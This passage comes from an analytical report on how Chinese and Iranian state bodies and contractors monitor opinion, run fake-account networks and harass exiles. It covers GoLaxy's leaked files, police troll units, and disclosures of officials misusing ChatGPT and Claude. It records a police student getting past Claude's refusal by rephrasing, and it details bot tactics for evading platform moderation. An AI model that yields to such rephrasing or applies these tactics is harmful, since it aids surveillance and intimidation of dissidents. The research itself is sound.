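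The year before, a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, had widened the market by making agencies at every level responsible for tracking and answering public opinion about themselves, so each office needed its own arrangement. Propaganda departments and the police buy most often, but ChinaFile also found courts, hospitals, tax offices, universities and the organisers of a horticultural exhibition among the customers. In Beijing alone, about 40 offices each sought their own system.

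No single company dominates the industry. Ohlberg found numerous vendors, many of them offshoots of state media such as *People's Daily* and Xinhua, selling overlapping products. Wang, Huang and Yin, who studied the media's part in the industry through interviews and fieldwork, call consulting a "third role" for Chinese media, after reporting and propaganda.

### What the products do

The industry's basic product is a crawler. In 2019 Liucheng, a county in the southern region of Guangxi, wanted one that would cover news media, WeChat, Weibo, television, forums and another 80 million sites, and rank the county's departments by popularity. Early warning still requires people, and the Beijing traffic police asked that year for at least three analysts to screen posts around the clock and issue warnings.

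Companies also write reports. On 7 February 2020, hours after the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang died, Warming High-Tech was drafting one for the central authorities. Police had punished Li for warning about COVID-19. The company's analysts described the grief online, advised officials to acknowledge Li's contribution, and urged them to shut down rumours from "foreign forces".

Offices can buy commenters too, and some list "Internet Commenters" in their tenders alongside the software. Others use their own employees or volunteers, and the Communist Youth League can call on a part-time network of 20 million. In Army Dog, an app made by the Beijing company Zhongke Dianji, an administrator assigns tasks to commenters, hands out talking points, sets the time and place of comments and tracks who has posted what. The Xinjiang Positive Energy app lets users share, with one tap, approved content about Xinjiang,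 where the state has interned ethnic minorities en masse. Vendors call these systems smart, but they mostly automate supervision, and Ohlberg points out that they still rely heavily on human operators.

### From milk powder to the Smart Propaganda System

GoLaxy grew out of a software laboratory at the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes a common pattern in which the Academy develops the talent and spins off companies that sell the results to state institutions. Another of these companies is Geedge Networks, which works on internet filtering.

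By 2009, GoLaxy was marketing its monitoring system to companies as well as officials. Its promotional material used the 2008 Sanlu scandal as an example of the kind of crisis the system would detect and contain. Sanlu was a dairy company whose infant formula was found to be contaminated with the industrial chemical melamine.

The company remains close to the institute, whose deputy director, Cheng Xueqi, is also GoLaxy's chairman. Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer company, is an investor, and The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) lists a Sugon vice president among GoLaxy's directors. The same profile lists GoLaxy's valuation as $44.2 million in August 2022, which is modest for a company that employed nearly 1,000 people, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*.

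Most of what is known about GoLaxy's monitoring business after 2009 comes from a leak. In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, received a link to a set of Chinese PDFs. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that an employee unhappy about pay and conditions appeared to have leaked them. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages that September. They are a disorganized mix of speeches, slide decks, design specifications, sales targets and research proposals. Most are undated, and the rest come mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023, though one specification is from March 2024.

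The central product in the files is the Smart Propaganda System, which the company calls GoPro. According to a speech written for the Academy's leaders, about 50 researchers built it from what GoLaxy's team had learned over years of opinion and intelligence analysis, starting without any national project or budget. The speaker asked the leaders for help building ties with the Cyberspace Administration, the Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of State Security. A staff plan for 2021 put off finding the system's core users until 2022 and 2023. The researchers seem to have designed much of the system before looking for customers, much as the Social Design Agency's staff later pitched their strategies to the Kremlin.

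GoLaxy had some customers by then. A shorter pitch lists parts of the system as already in use at the State Council's Hong Kong and Macao office, the Ministry of State Security and military intelligence.

### How the system works

First, a crawling platform gathers material on Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States, India and other places from eight million sources, groups it into the day's main political events, and estimates where each outlet and account stands on them. The New York Times found that the platform collected 1.8 million WeChat articles a day and four million posts from X, but only 10,000 from Facebook.

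The posts are then used to profile the people who wrote them. The institute's researchers built a search tool called PYou, using data that came partly from GoLaxy. Its profiles combine a person's attributes, behaviour, posts and relationships, and the team also wanted each user's sex, age, occupation, location and education. They aimed to cover 200,000 of the roughly 750,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong. PYou had one edition for Twitter, with 32 million accounts, and another for Weibo, with 45 million. A related database design has fields for real name, birthday, email address and whether the person has passed the real-name verification that Chinese platforms require.

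The system uses fake accounts to talk to the targets it has picked. An account-raising program covers twelve foreign platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn and Reddit. Operators give each invented person a nationality, language, time zone, set of interests, social role and political leaning, and the program selects actions to match. It treats new accounts differently from old ones and from those that have just left a platform's safe mode. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab, describes a further plan for at least 100 personas that can converse in Mandarin, Hoklo (Taiwanese) and English across ten scripted scenarios.

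To produce content, the software can complete sentences, suggest source material, reword a draft in several ways, and write long articles. People find the weak spots in the other side's argument. One example in the files is answering Western criticism of China's pandemic policy with Elon Musk's praise for it. According to the New York Times, GoLaxy tried this using fake Facebook accounts, but it does not seem to have made much difference.

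A single console posts, comments and reposts through several hundred bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. Under scheduling rules from November 2020, many bots could publish the same message at once, but no bot could repeat it within four hours, and each post occupied a bot for five minutes. Likes and follows had to be hours apart, partly because the team had too few IP addresses.

Feedback is the least developed step. A research proposal in the files would complete the cycle by evaluating each campaign's effect, including through rehearsals in a simulated battlefield. The New York Times could not tell from the documents how well any campaign had worked, or whether GoLaxy had ever used the system to write and send out propaganda automatically.

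### Hong Kong, Taiwan and Congress

GoLaxy used Hong Kong as its showcase. The company claims in its pitch that the system picked out, from 180,000 local Twitter users, more than 3,000 people, 100 opinion leaders and 20 news outlets involved in arguments over the 2020 national security law and a possible visit to Taiwan by the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo. The New York Times reports that the company then pushed out messages playing down opposition to the law. A planning deck proposed the city's legislative election as a next step. Staff would build up a batch of accounts and reply under anti-Beijing accounts in a reasonable tone to encourage the opposition to split.

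Hong Kong is Chinese territory, so these targets were domestic if judged by where they lived, though they were targeted on American platforms. Taiwan is the better test because its voters live beyond the reach of the mainland's police.

The Taiwan files are also more detailed. They include profiles of 170 politicians, a database of political parties with a field for each party's attitude towards China, and about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every resident. A profiling project would have sorted people in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 in each group, for use in divisive campaigns. The client list includes the Taiwan Affairs Office and Unit 61716, the military unit that runs psychological operations against Taiwan.

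A weekly GoLaxy report for 25 November to 1 December 2023, six weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, shows what a customer might have received. The analysts counted 634,448 posts and interactions and charted the mood around each camp. They acknowledged that only 6 percent of the discussion was positive about a proposal to let mainland students work in Taiwan, made by the party Beijing found easier to deal with. Their recommendations included preparing for a victory by the Democratic Progressive Party, which did win, and mobilising an "online army" against that party's claim that its main rival was selling Taiwan out to China. Apart from the online army, the report takes the same form as Warming High-Tech's on Li Wenliang, describing the public mood and then advising how to respond.

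It is unknown whether anyone followed the advice. Doublethink Lab identified four accounts that it was confident GoLaxy ran, because the company's engineers had followed or befriended two of them. That is far fewer than several hundred, and Ohlberg describes the accounts as at an early stage.

Accounts differ on the figure that drew most attention in Washington, 117 members of Congress. The New York Times reported profiles of 117 current and former members, and all those named in the documents were Republicans. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) counted at least 117 sitting lawmakers. The Online Citizen describes data on every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. Someone may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a number of people. The difference matters because a list of 117 chosen Republicans would suggest targeting, while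 any database on American politics would contain a full roster.

None of these accounts describes what GoLaxy did with the profiles. The company's March 2024 specification for an analysis system includes a template for following the US presidential election, with results from ABC News, campaign finance data from the Federal Election Commission, and forecasts from pollsters and bookmakers. Policies that touched on China would appear in red. The specification provides for searching, charting and writing reports, which an embassy might also want, but not for posting. Former US officials told the New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

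### The denial

GoLaxy told the New York Times that it had built no bot network and had done no work related to Hong Kong or other elections. It called the newspaper's information "misinformation", said that its products relied mainly on open-source data, and described itself as a "purely independent commercial enterprise".

Parts of this may be true, since much of what the files describe is public data. But the claim about elections is hard to reconcile with a weekly report on Taiwan's election that ends with the company's full name. The claim of independence does not fit the speech to the Academy's leaders, in which the speaker presented GoPro on behalf of a laboratory at the state institute, or GoLaxy's own past advertising, which listed security and military bodies among its clients. After the newspaper contacted the company, references to national security work disappeared from its website,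 and Goldstein saw a whole section on government relationships removed. These deletions don't prove that the documents are accurate, because a company afraid of sanctions might have made them even if the documents were inaccurate.

### Why vendors cover foreign platforms

One of two reasons Ohlberg gives for the industry's interest in Western social media is that Chinese citizens and the diaspora use it, so a scandal that embarrasses a Chinese office can start there. Even authorities in small cities with hardly any international exposure now want suppliers who cover Western platforms and can control thousands of fake accounts. In 2019 the committee that manages Tiananmen Square sought a contractor to monitor "hostile overseas platforms" for Chinese-language posts about the area. Such work extends domestic control to what Chinese people post on foreign platforms, and it requires little change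 to the product.

The other reason is competition with the West, in which military and state security units want to shape foreign opinion. The Washington Post's *China harvests masses of data on Western targets* (2022) reviewed documents for more than 300 government projects since the start of 2020 and found orders for software to collect data on foreign targets from Twitter and Facebook. A product that works in Chinese on Chinese platforms lacks much of what this work requires.

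### What a domestic system meets abroad

In China, GoLaxy's customer can have a post removed, and the platform has to cooperate. On Facebook, X and other foreign platforms, which GoLaxy calls "uncontrolled overseas environments", the company must try to get past the moderators like any other spammer.

Commenting software's main strength is scale, which is easy to achieve when platforms cooperate with the state. Western platforms look for accounts that act together, so bulk automation gets them caught. GoLaxy therefore moved towards imitating single users. Its rule was one person, one device, one cluster of accounts, with foreign phone numbers and proxy addresses. Each persona kept a stable IP address and a fixed time zone. This made the accounts harder to detect but more expensive to run, and the company was already short of money. In the speech to the Academy, the team admitted that raising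 bots abroad took a great deal of resources and that the system still fell short of what the state needed. They were asking for funding at the time, so they had some reason to stress the difficulty, but the shortage of IP addresses in their own scheduling rules also suggests that they lacked resources.

Language is the other constraint. A Chinese county can find plenty of people to write comments in Chinese, but few who can argue convincingly in a foreign language.

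One domestic function does work abroad. Fake accounts can report a critic's posts en masse until the platform takes them down, or flood a forum at a sensitive moment, which Ohlberg calls de facto censorship. Even crude networks can do this, because it doesn't require good English or believable personas.

### What language models change

Language models help most with the staffing problem, because they can write in many languages and reword a message many times. GoLaxy advertises its use of DeepSeek's models. Most of the dated files are older than the current generation of models, so the company's writing tools are presumably better now than the documents suggest. Models help much less with getting phone numbers, IP addresses and accounts with a believable history, which were GoLaxy's bottleneck.

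Vanderbilt's Brett Benson, the political scientist who studied the files with Goldstein, told The Record that the personas' ability to adapt was "kind of spooky", and both men regard the system as operational. Ohlberg is more cautious. She finds that fully autonomous systems still seem to be largely in testing and that most products depend on human operators, and she warns against both exaggerating and underestimating the industry's effect. Her view fits the evidence better, because the claims about adaptable personas rest on GoLaxy's own descriptions of its product, and investigators have found only a few immature accounts. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations and considers GoLaxy important, made a similar point to the New York Times: "Information operations are harder than they sound."

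Influence operations can also get their text without this industry. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) describes Chinese-speaking people who used ChatGPT to make slogans and cartoons against US trade policy, which later appeared on X. OpenAI judged that the Chinese efforts it caught had little or no effect.

### Beijing TRS

GoLaxy is unusual because somebody leaked its files, and other companies may do similar work that has not been exposed. Beijing TRS Information Technology, a publicly listed vendor, names the Ministry of State Security and several defence-related units among its customers. It also sells an online commenter system, though Ohlberg could not establish whether those customers use it. TRS specialises in predicting election results, serves Chinese companies expanding abroad, and has access to Huawei's overseas sales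 channels through a partnership. These facts are consistent with both foreign influence work and ordinary business intelligence, so this report grades both TRS's software and its methods as "not shown".

### Grading GoLaxy

For methods, the evidence supports a rating of *shown* for the routine of monitoring opinion, reporting on it and advising officials. GoLaxy was selling monitoring to Chinese officials in 2009, and in 2023 its analysts applied the routine to Taiwanese voters. The research proposal explicitly describes a move from older opinion systems, which serve public security and social stability at home, to a new one that has to work in a contested global setting and steer opinion as well as monitor it.

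The grade does not cover the fake personas. The account-raising rules deal with the defences of foreign platforms, and nothing links them to the apps that manage commenters in China. The planning deck for Hong Kong recommended surveying existing technology and adapting it wherever possible, which suggests the team expected to get some of its posting tools elsewhere.

Software is harder to grade, because GoLaxy's staff described the system differently to different readers. They told the Academy's leaders that GoPro was the product of a decade's work on intelligence analysis, but their research proposal called it essentially different from existing opinion and intelligence systems. They had reason to stress a track record to superiors and novelty in a grant application, so neither statement settles whether GoPro grew out of earlier systems. PYou, a single tool with Weibo and Twitter editions,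 is better evidence, but its description does not establish which edition came first or that any Chinese office used the Weibo edition to control people at home. The grade is therefore *likely* for the collection and profiling software and *not shown* for the software that runs the fake accounts.

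## Chinese police units that work at home and abroad

GoLaxy and its competitors sell monitoring software and fake accounts to the Chinese police, but some police units also run covert accounts themselves. Unlike contractors, police officers can question or detain a critic's relatives. The most detailed view of how such units work comes from a ChatGPT user's requests for help with paperwork.

### Reports on "cyber special operations"

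OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, and described the case in February 2026. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert influence operations against opponents in China and abroad. CyberScoop noted that all of this material came from a single account.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked for a more ambitious plan, to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. Under the six-part draft, operators would post negative comments about her and email complaints to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents. They would use fake accounts and recruit local internet users to stir up anger over the cost of living. They would also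 accuse her of far-right leanings, turn attention from China to US tariffs, and spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped. At the end of October the user came back and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation. The report covered the first five parts of the plan but left out Inner Mongolia, the subject that had started the quarrel. The user wrote that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and that platforms had taken down almost 200 of its accounts within days.

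The refusal seems to have hindered the operation very little. The user's reports mention experiments with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and the posts that OpenAI later found did not appear to come from ChatGPT.

### What investigators could match

Investigators searched for a hashtag named in the status report, roughly "right-wing symbiont" in Japanese, and found small numbers of posts from late October on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. Memes posted with it tied Takaichi to a nationalist group and criticised the effect of US tariffs on Japanese farming. In November a second hashtag appeared, with the same meaning in more natural Japanese. A YouTube channel created on 27 October posted the same video under both hashtags, so the operators had probably corrected their wording.

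One X account connects this campaign to the harassment of exiles. On 19 November it posted five tweets with the hashtag. Its only earlier activity was nine replies, in January 2025, to a tweet by Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li" whose account collects protest footage and censored news from China. The replies insulted Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders and accused them of spying for foreigners. The simpler explanation is that the same operators targeted both Li and the politician, although the account could have been sold in the ten months between.

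The evidence linking the teams to Spamouflage is a website. The user wrote that the teams had built a site publishing sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, to put psychological pressure on them, and described it as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase is the logo of Revealscum, a site that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 and linked to Spamouflage. The site was real and the user knew its name, although an official might claim credit for another unit's work.

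Some of the user's other statements also left public traces.

| What the user reported | What OpenAI found in public |
|---|---|
| A false announcement that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone | An X account posing as his funeral committee, which posted an obituary on 24 August 2023; Voice of America had reported the same hoax |
| Thousands of abuse reports against the dissident Hui Bo, and dozens of copies of his account | X had restricted his account, and the copies came up in searches; who filed the reports is unknown |
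| Fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names, made before the dissidents could join | Five copies of Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches for others |
| A smear tying three named dissidents to one sex scandal | Posts on several platforms, from about mid-2023, that always named the same three people |
| Operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No public trace |
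| Forged papers from a US county court, shown to a platform to get content removed | No public trace |

Like the last two rows, the figures for the size of the effort rest only on the user's word. The user claimed that 300 operators in one province worked on influence operations across Chinese and foreign platforms, and mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. The reports listed over 100 tactics and more than 300 foreign platforms. They counted millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, and tens of thousands abroad. By those counts, domestic posts outnumbered foreign ones by more than ten to one. The troll factory in St Petersburg also assigned most of its staff to work aimed at Russian readers.

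The unit reached few people abroad. The user recorded that it had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3 percent, drew over 300 shares or comments. This self-reported figure probably overstates the unit's reach, since some of those shares may have come from its own accounts. The posts that OpenAI found itself did no better. No video on the YouTube channel had more than four views by late November, most of the tweets had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

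### The 912 group

American prosecutors had described a similar police unit almost three years earlier, in April 2023, when they charged 34 officers of the Ministry of Public Security with harassing Chinese nationals living in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to a task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group. All of them are believed to be in China, and no court has tested the evidence.

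The complaint describes how the group worked. A Bloomberg report carried by Stars and Stripes (2023) describes dozens of officers working in the offices of Beijing's municipal police, with laptops, television sets and beds for nights when the work ran around the clock. One fake American persona, "Stacey Altman" of Sparks, Nevada, dates from 2016. SC Media's *DoJ: China ran troll farm targeting US-based Chinese dissidents* adds that shifts had between four and ten officers. New members received a guide explaining how to register an account, change its profile picture, install a translation tool, and translate and post articles from approved websites. They then had to answer replies so that they did not appear to be flooding the site. To pass as Americans, officers joined religious and pop culture groups. The task force tracked each officer's performance and rewarded those who ran several personas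 without getting caught.

Headquarters sent the group topics for its work aimed at the American public. In about August 2021 it told officers to argue that people who kept pursuing the theory that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory should investigate American laboratories too. In May 2022 it told them to use the second anniversary of George Floyd's death to attack US police. The group also had a standing order to harass one critic, whose description closely matches the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui. Officers monitored his accounts every day, including holidays, sent him death threats and demanded his arrest. One officer allegedly posted about him 120 times on Facebook.

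The group also broke up online meetings. When a dissident held a videoconference to commemorate the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, officers posted threats in the chat. They drowned out another meeting, on countering communism, with loud music and screaming. Prosecutors allege that the police also put the father of one US-based dissident under house arrest in China. In a companion case, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged*, prosecutors accuse six police officers and two officials of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, of directing an employee of a US telecommunications company to remove dissidents from its platform.

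Wang Wenbin, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the charges a manipulation of facts.

This is good evidence that one police unit both harassed exiles and posed as Americans to influence other Americans. It is weaker evidence of transfer from domestic work, because the charges do not depend on what the 34 officers did before they joined the group, or on whether any of them also worked on Chinese platforms. The house arrest was domestic work, since it had to be carried out in China, but other officers presumably did it.

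### Spamouflage

Researchers at the analysis company Graphika first described the network in 2019. In August 2023, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) linked it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages. The operation was active on more than 50 platforms and forums, including TripAdvisor and a Nigerian discussion board. Meta thought it was probably the largest cross-platform covert influence operation found by then.

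Clusters of accounts in different parts of China posted on a schedule like that of office workers. They were active in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, stopped for lunch and supper, and posted again in the evening. Some clusters hundreds of miles apart shared the same proxy servers, often in the United States. Hundreds of accounts posted identical first-person comments, and operators occasionally pasted in the serial number from what looks like a numbered list. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that a central body supplied both the internet access and the content.

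This arrangement gives staff little reason to care about readers. Operators bought Facebook Pages from spammers in countries such as Vietnam and Bangladesh and often started posting without changing anything, so one Page switched abruptly from lingerie ads in Chinese to English posts about riots in Kazakhstan. About 560,000 accounts followed the network's Pages, but most were probably fake and came from countries the operation was not targeting. In September 2022 its accounts were still announcing the previous month's visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Nimmo and colleagues suggest the operators may simply have been trying to fill a production quota, which would fit the performance tracking in the 912 group and the post counts in the ChatGPT user's reports.

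"It really is all one operation," Nimmo told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2023). But Meta did not publish the evidence behind the link to law enforcement, and the three attributions are less independent than they look, because Nimmo helped to identify Spamouflage at Graphika and led the work at Meta before moving to OpenAI. The American prosecutors are a separate source, but they did not mention Spamouflage when they announced the charges, and Meta did not name the 912 group. The February 2026 case adds an account from an insider linked to the police, who described one of the network's websites as the teams' own work.

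### Watching the marchers

Officials need to know what exiles are doing before they can harass them. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes likely Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the sales material, the tool read posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, looking especially for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The operators claimed to have sent their findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify these claims or whether anyone had put the tool into service. The code mostly referred to a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

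The name adds "overseas" to the ordinary term for public opinion monitoring. This may mean that the product was adapted from a domestic one, but a vendor would also use this name for a product built for foreign platforms from the start.

Anthropic saw more of the domestic work. In one investigation, it banned three linked sets of users in municipal public and state security work, all doing "stability maintenance". A municipal cyber police unit had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a pipeline. The pipeline pulled posts from web pages, queried a government surveillance database, and sent supervisors a daily report on politically sensitive incidents. Most of this was domestic monitoring, but the pipeline also followed Teacher Li's account.

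The second user was a police academy student who asked Claude to process a weekly stability maintenance report. Claude refused, but after the student rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Some were petitioners, people who take grievances to higher authorities, and officials were to intercept them on the way. Others were to face coercive interviews or close monitoring of their movements and messages.

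The third user, a local state security bureau, ran a daily pipeline that produced "situational awareness" briefings in government templates. The bureau collected material from a set list of civil society outlets, described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and labelled major human rights organisations hostile forces. It also asked for details of events abroad, including the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. It then turned the routine into a manual for the rest of the office, including a prompt that told Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the state.

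According to Anthropic, all three users looked for people at home who were likely to file grievances, so that officials could stop them first, and extended the monitoring to dissidents abroad. The cyber police and the state security bureau therefore used one routine for both a petitioner in a Chinese city and an activist in Canada. To cover targets abroad, the bureau kept the same template and added names and venues to a list.

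### A contractor, a religious affairs desk and Syria

A contractor seems to have run a second operation. Its software collected 15 to 30 or more articles and posts a day from sources including Weibo, X and Telegram. Claude scored each one for political sensitivity and rewrote it in approved language, changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and putting "human rights violations" in scare quotes. The resulting briefings covered labour and student activists, ethnic minorities, the diaspora and politicians in Taiwan. Some recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out, and others proposed ways to recast foreign reporting as hostile. Chinese companies sell the same service to county governments, but this operation also covered exiles and foreign newspapers.

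The religious affairs desk focused more on targets abroad. One operator ran four streams of work at once and used Claude to fill in dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state calls an "evil cult". Each template had a space for scandals and for *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", meaning leverage that officials can exploit. The operator also gathered birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings. Anthropic reports that an office which once needed many teams of analysts was producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. China's religious affairs system supervises believers at home, but most of the targets that Anthropic lists were outside the mainland, so the desk's work may always have been directed abroad.

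The recruitment operation in Syria shows what domestic police powers can add to work abroad. The operator, who spoke no Arabic, collected messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels and used Claude to turn them into profiles of people who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The profiles noted money trouble, separation from family and disillusionment. Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated incoming replies and, acting as an Arabic-speaking expert, checked the deception for mistakes. The operator offered payment for reports on the units.

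The operator also marked which targets still had family in Xinjiang. Anthropic notes that this information gives the operator leverage only if China's domestic security services cooperate. A separate plan targeted Uyghur diaspora journalists, particularly at the *Uyghur Post*, with mass abuse reports, bot accounts and efforts to present the outlet as a foreign front. Anthropic did not report that anyone carried out this plan.

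Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital repression, analysed surveillance cases reported by Anthropic in October 2026 and urged AI companies to do more to notify victims and preserve evidence. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), every case they discussed came from Anthropic's report, so their commentary does not independently confirm the cases.

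### Silencing exiles and persuading foreigners

These police units do two jobs abroad, and the evidence for each is different. To silence an exile, operators need to reach only that person, who is probably already reading their messages. They don't need to persuade the public. The user in the February 2026 case described posting abuse under Hui Bo's tweets until he argued back, then reporting his replies as violations so that X would restrict him. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, called this "the weaponization of platform governance" and argued that likes and retweets are the wrong way to measure Chinese operations.

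A post with no likes can still frighten the person it names, particularly when operators combine it with pressure offline. The user described plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's family, photographed them, and circulated the pictures as if they were authentic. In other cases officers made false accusations to a suspect's landlord or employer. When operators posed as US immigration officials, they seem to have been trying to recreate in America the warning that an officer in China could deliver in person.

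Baker also proposes judging such operations by institutional capacity, meaning staff, accounts and routines, but this measures effort and does not show whether they succeed. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or stopped altogether. These are the right outcomes to count, but OpenAI could confirm little of the claim. As of 30 November 2025, Teacher Li, Hui Bo and a pro-Taiwan account that was also targeted were all still active on X, though Hui Bo's account was restricted, and nobody can count the exiles who never started posting.

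Persuading foreigners requires an audience, so likes and shares are a fair measure of whether a campaign is working. The Takaichi campaign did badly by that measure, as Spamouflage mostly had before. The same problem recurs in OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts from China. People in the first cluster probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as ordinary Americans and wrote comments complaining that data centres were pushing up electricity prices. They also tried to generate insults against Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused.

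The second cluster is more useful for testing whether domestic control transfers to foreign influence operations. Its users asked for risk assessments of public opinion about protests, school bullying, petitioning, traffic enforcement and crowds in Shanghai, all routine concerns for a Chinese police office. They also requested English comments and cartoons against US tariffs, as well as content in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. One user called the accounts a "water army", the usual Chinese term for large groups of fake commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for, and rated the foreign campaign Category One.

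### Grades for the police

The grades depend on what the police did abroad, so the table has separate entries for watching exiles, harassing them, and running campaigns aimed at foreign publics.

| What the police reused | Watching exiles | Harassing exiles | Persuading foreign publics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and command | Shown | Likely | Likely |
| Methods | Shown | Likely | Not shown |
| Data | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

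The top grades are based on users' sessions with Claude, in which Anthropic saw one cyber police unit cover both incidents in China and a dissident abroad as part of the same daily routine. For harassment, the main evidence is the ChatGPT user's statement that 300 operators worked on both Chinese and foreign platforms. Outsiders cannot check that number, but enough of the user's other statements match public posts to make the account credible. The hoax about Jie Lijian's death also circulated on both the Chinese internet and X.

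Staff get the same grade for persuading foreigners because two sets of operators, the February user and the tariff cluster, worked on both Chinese public opinion and foreign campaigns. Methods don't get the same grade because posing as a clerk in Nevada, joining a church group on Facebook and translating memes into Japanese are skills for foreign platforms, and the 912 group's guide dealt with getting past those platforms' defences. Operators flood discussions with comments both at home and abroad, but commercial spammers do this too.

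The documented cases offer surprisingly little clear evidence that police use their domestic files against people abroad, though they hold files on almost everyone they would want to pressure. Information mostly travels the other way, from WhatsApp groups in Syria or protest announcements in the West to officials in China. The cyber police pipeline did query a government database, but Anthropic did not report a query about anyone abroad. The private details on Revealscum could have come from police records or from hackers, and the Syrian operator could have learned about relatives in Xinjiang from the chats themselves. The case of the father under house arrest comes closest to showing such use. Police had to know whose father he was, but they may not have needed a file for that because the dissident was well known.

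It is harder to tell whether the domestic work came first than whether domestic and foreign work overlap. Anthropic describes users who extended a stability maintenance program to people abroad, so surveillance *likely* began at home. That order is *not shown* for the fake accounts. The earliest dated persona in the 912 case was an American one from 2016, and the provincial teams may have covered both domestic and foreign platforms from the start.

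Control at home explains much of what makes the campaigns against exiles a serious threat, because the police can detain an exile's father, which no company could do for them. It explains rather little about campaigns aimed at the Japanese or American public, because the police can buy much of what those campaigns need. Any marketing company can supply fake accounts that pose as Americans and complain about electricity prices, and Spamouflage bought many of its Facebook Pages from spammers.

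## Iran's propaganda offices and cyber contractors

Like some Chinese police units, Iran's propaganda offices do both domestic and foreign work, and their staff put in writing that they intended to do both. But the best-documented Iranian attempt to influence foreigners, a campaign of threats against American voters in 2020, came from a hacking company with almost no known role in controlling Iranians.

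### Three offices on Claude

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic banned three accounts whose users worked in or for Iranian propaganda institutions. One user worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), a branch of the culture ministry with attachés in other countries. Another worked for the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, the province around Mashhad. That office ran a "cognitive warfare" command room out of a seminary. Anthropic linked the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

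Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. But they named their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation, and their documents had institutional footers. Public sources confirmed several of the roles. The attribution is therefore firmer than in most of the Chinese cases, where OpenAI often could not tell which office a user worked for.

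The users had Claude write planning documents as much as posts, including operating manuals, sets of personas, lists of targets, early-warning procedures and schedules for amplifying a message. Documents with official ICCO branding set out a nine-part portfolio of influence work abroad and a full plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The ICCO user wrote that the job of a cultural attaché was "not to be the narrator, but the director", meaning that other people should appear to tell the story. So some posts looked like the work of foreign writers or independent news outlets, and some hashtag campaigns looked as if ordinary citizens had started them.

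All three users shared a doctrine they called "soft war" or "cognitive warfare", a non-military plan to shape public opinion inside and outside Iran. Anthropic did not report that the offices shared staff or coordinated their posts.

### Explanatory jihad

The doctrine of *jihad al-tabyin*, or explanatory jihad, treats producing propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. Ali Khamenei introduced it as Supreme Leader in 2021, according to Shabtab News (2025). Sinaiee (2022) reported for the broadcaster Iran International, in *Iran Leader Orders 'Vindication Jihad,' Hybrid War Against Foes*, that Khamenei was ordering officials to wage it by 8 February 2022.

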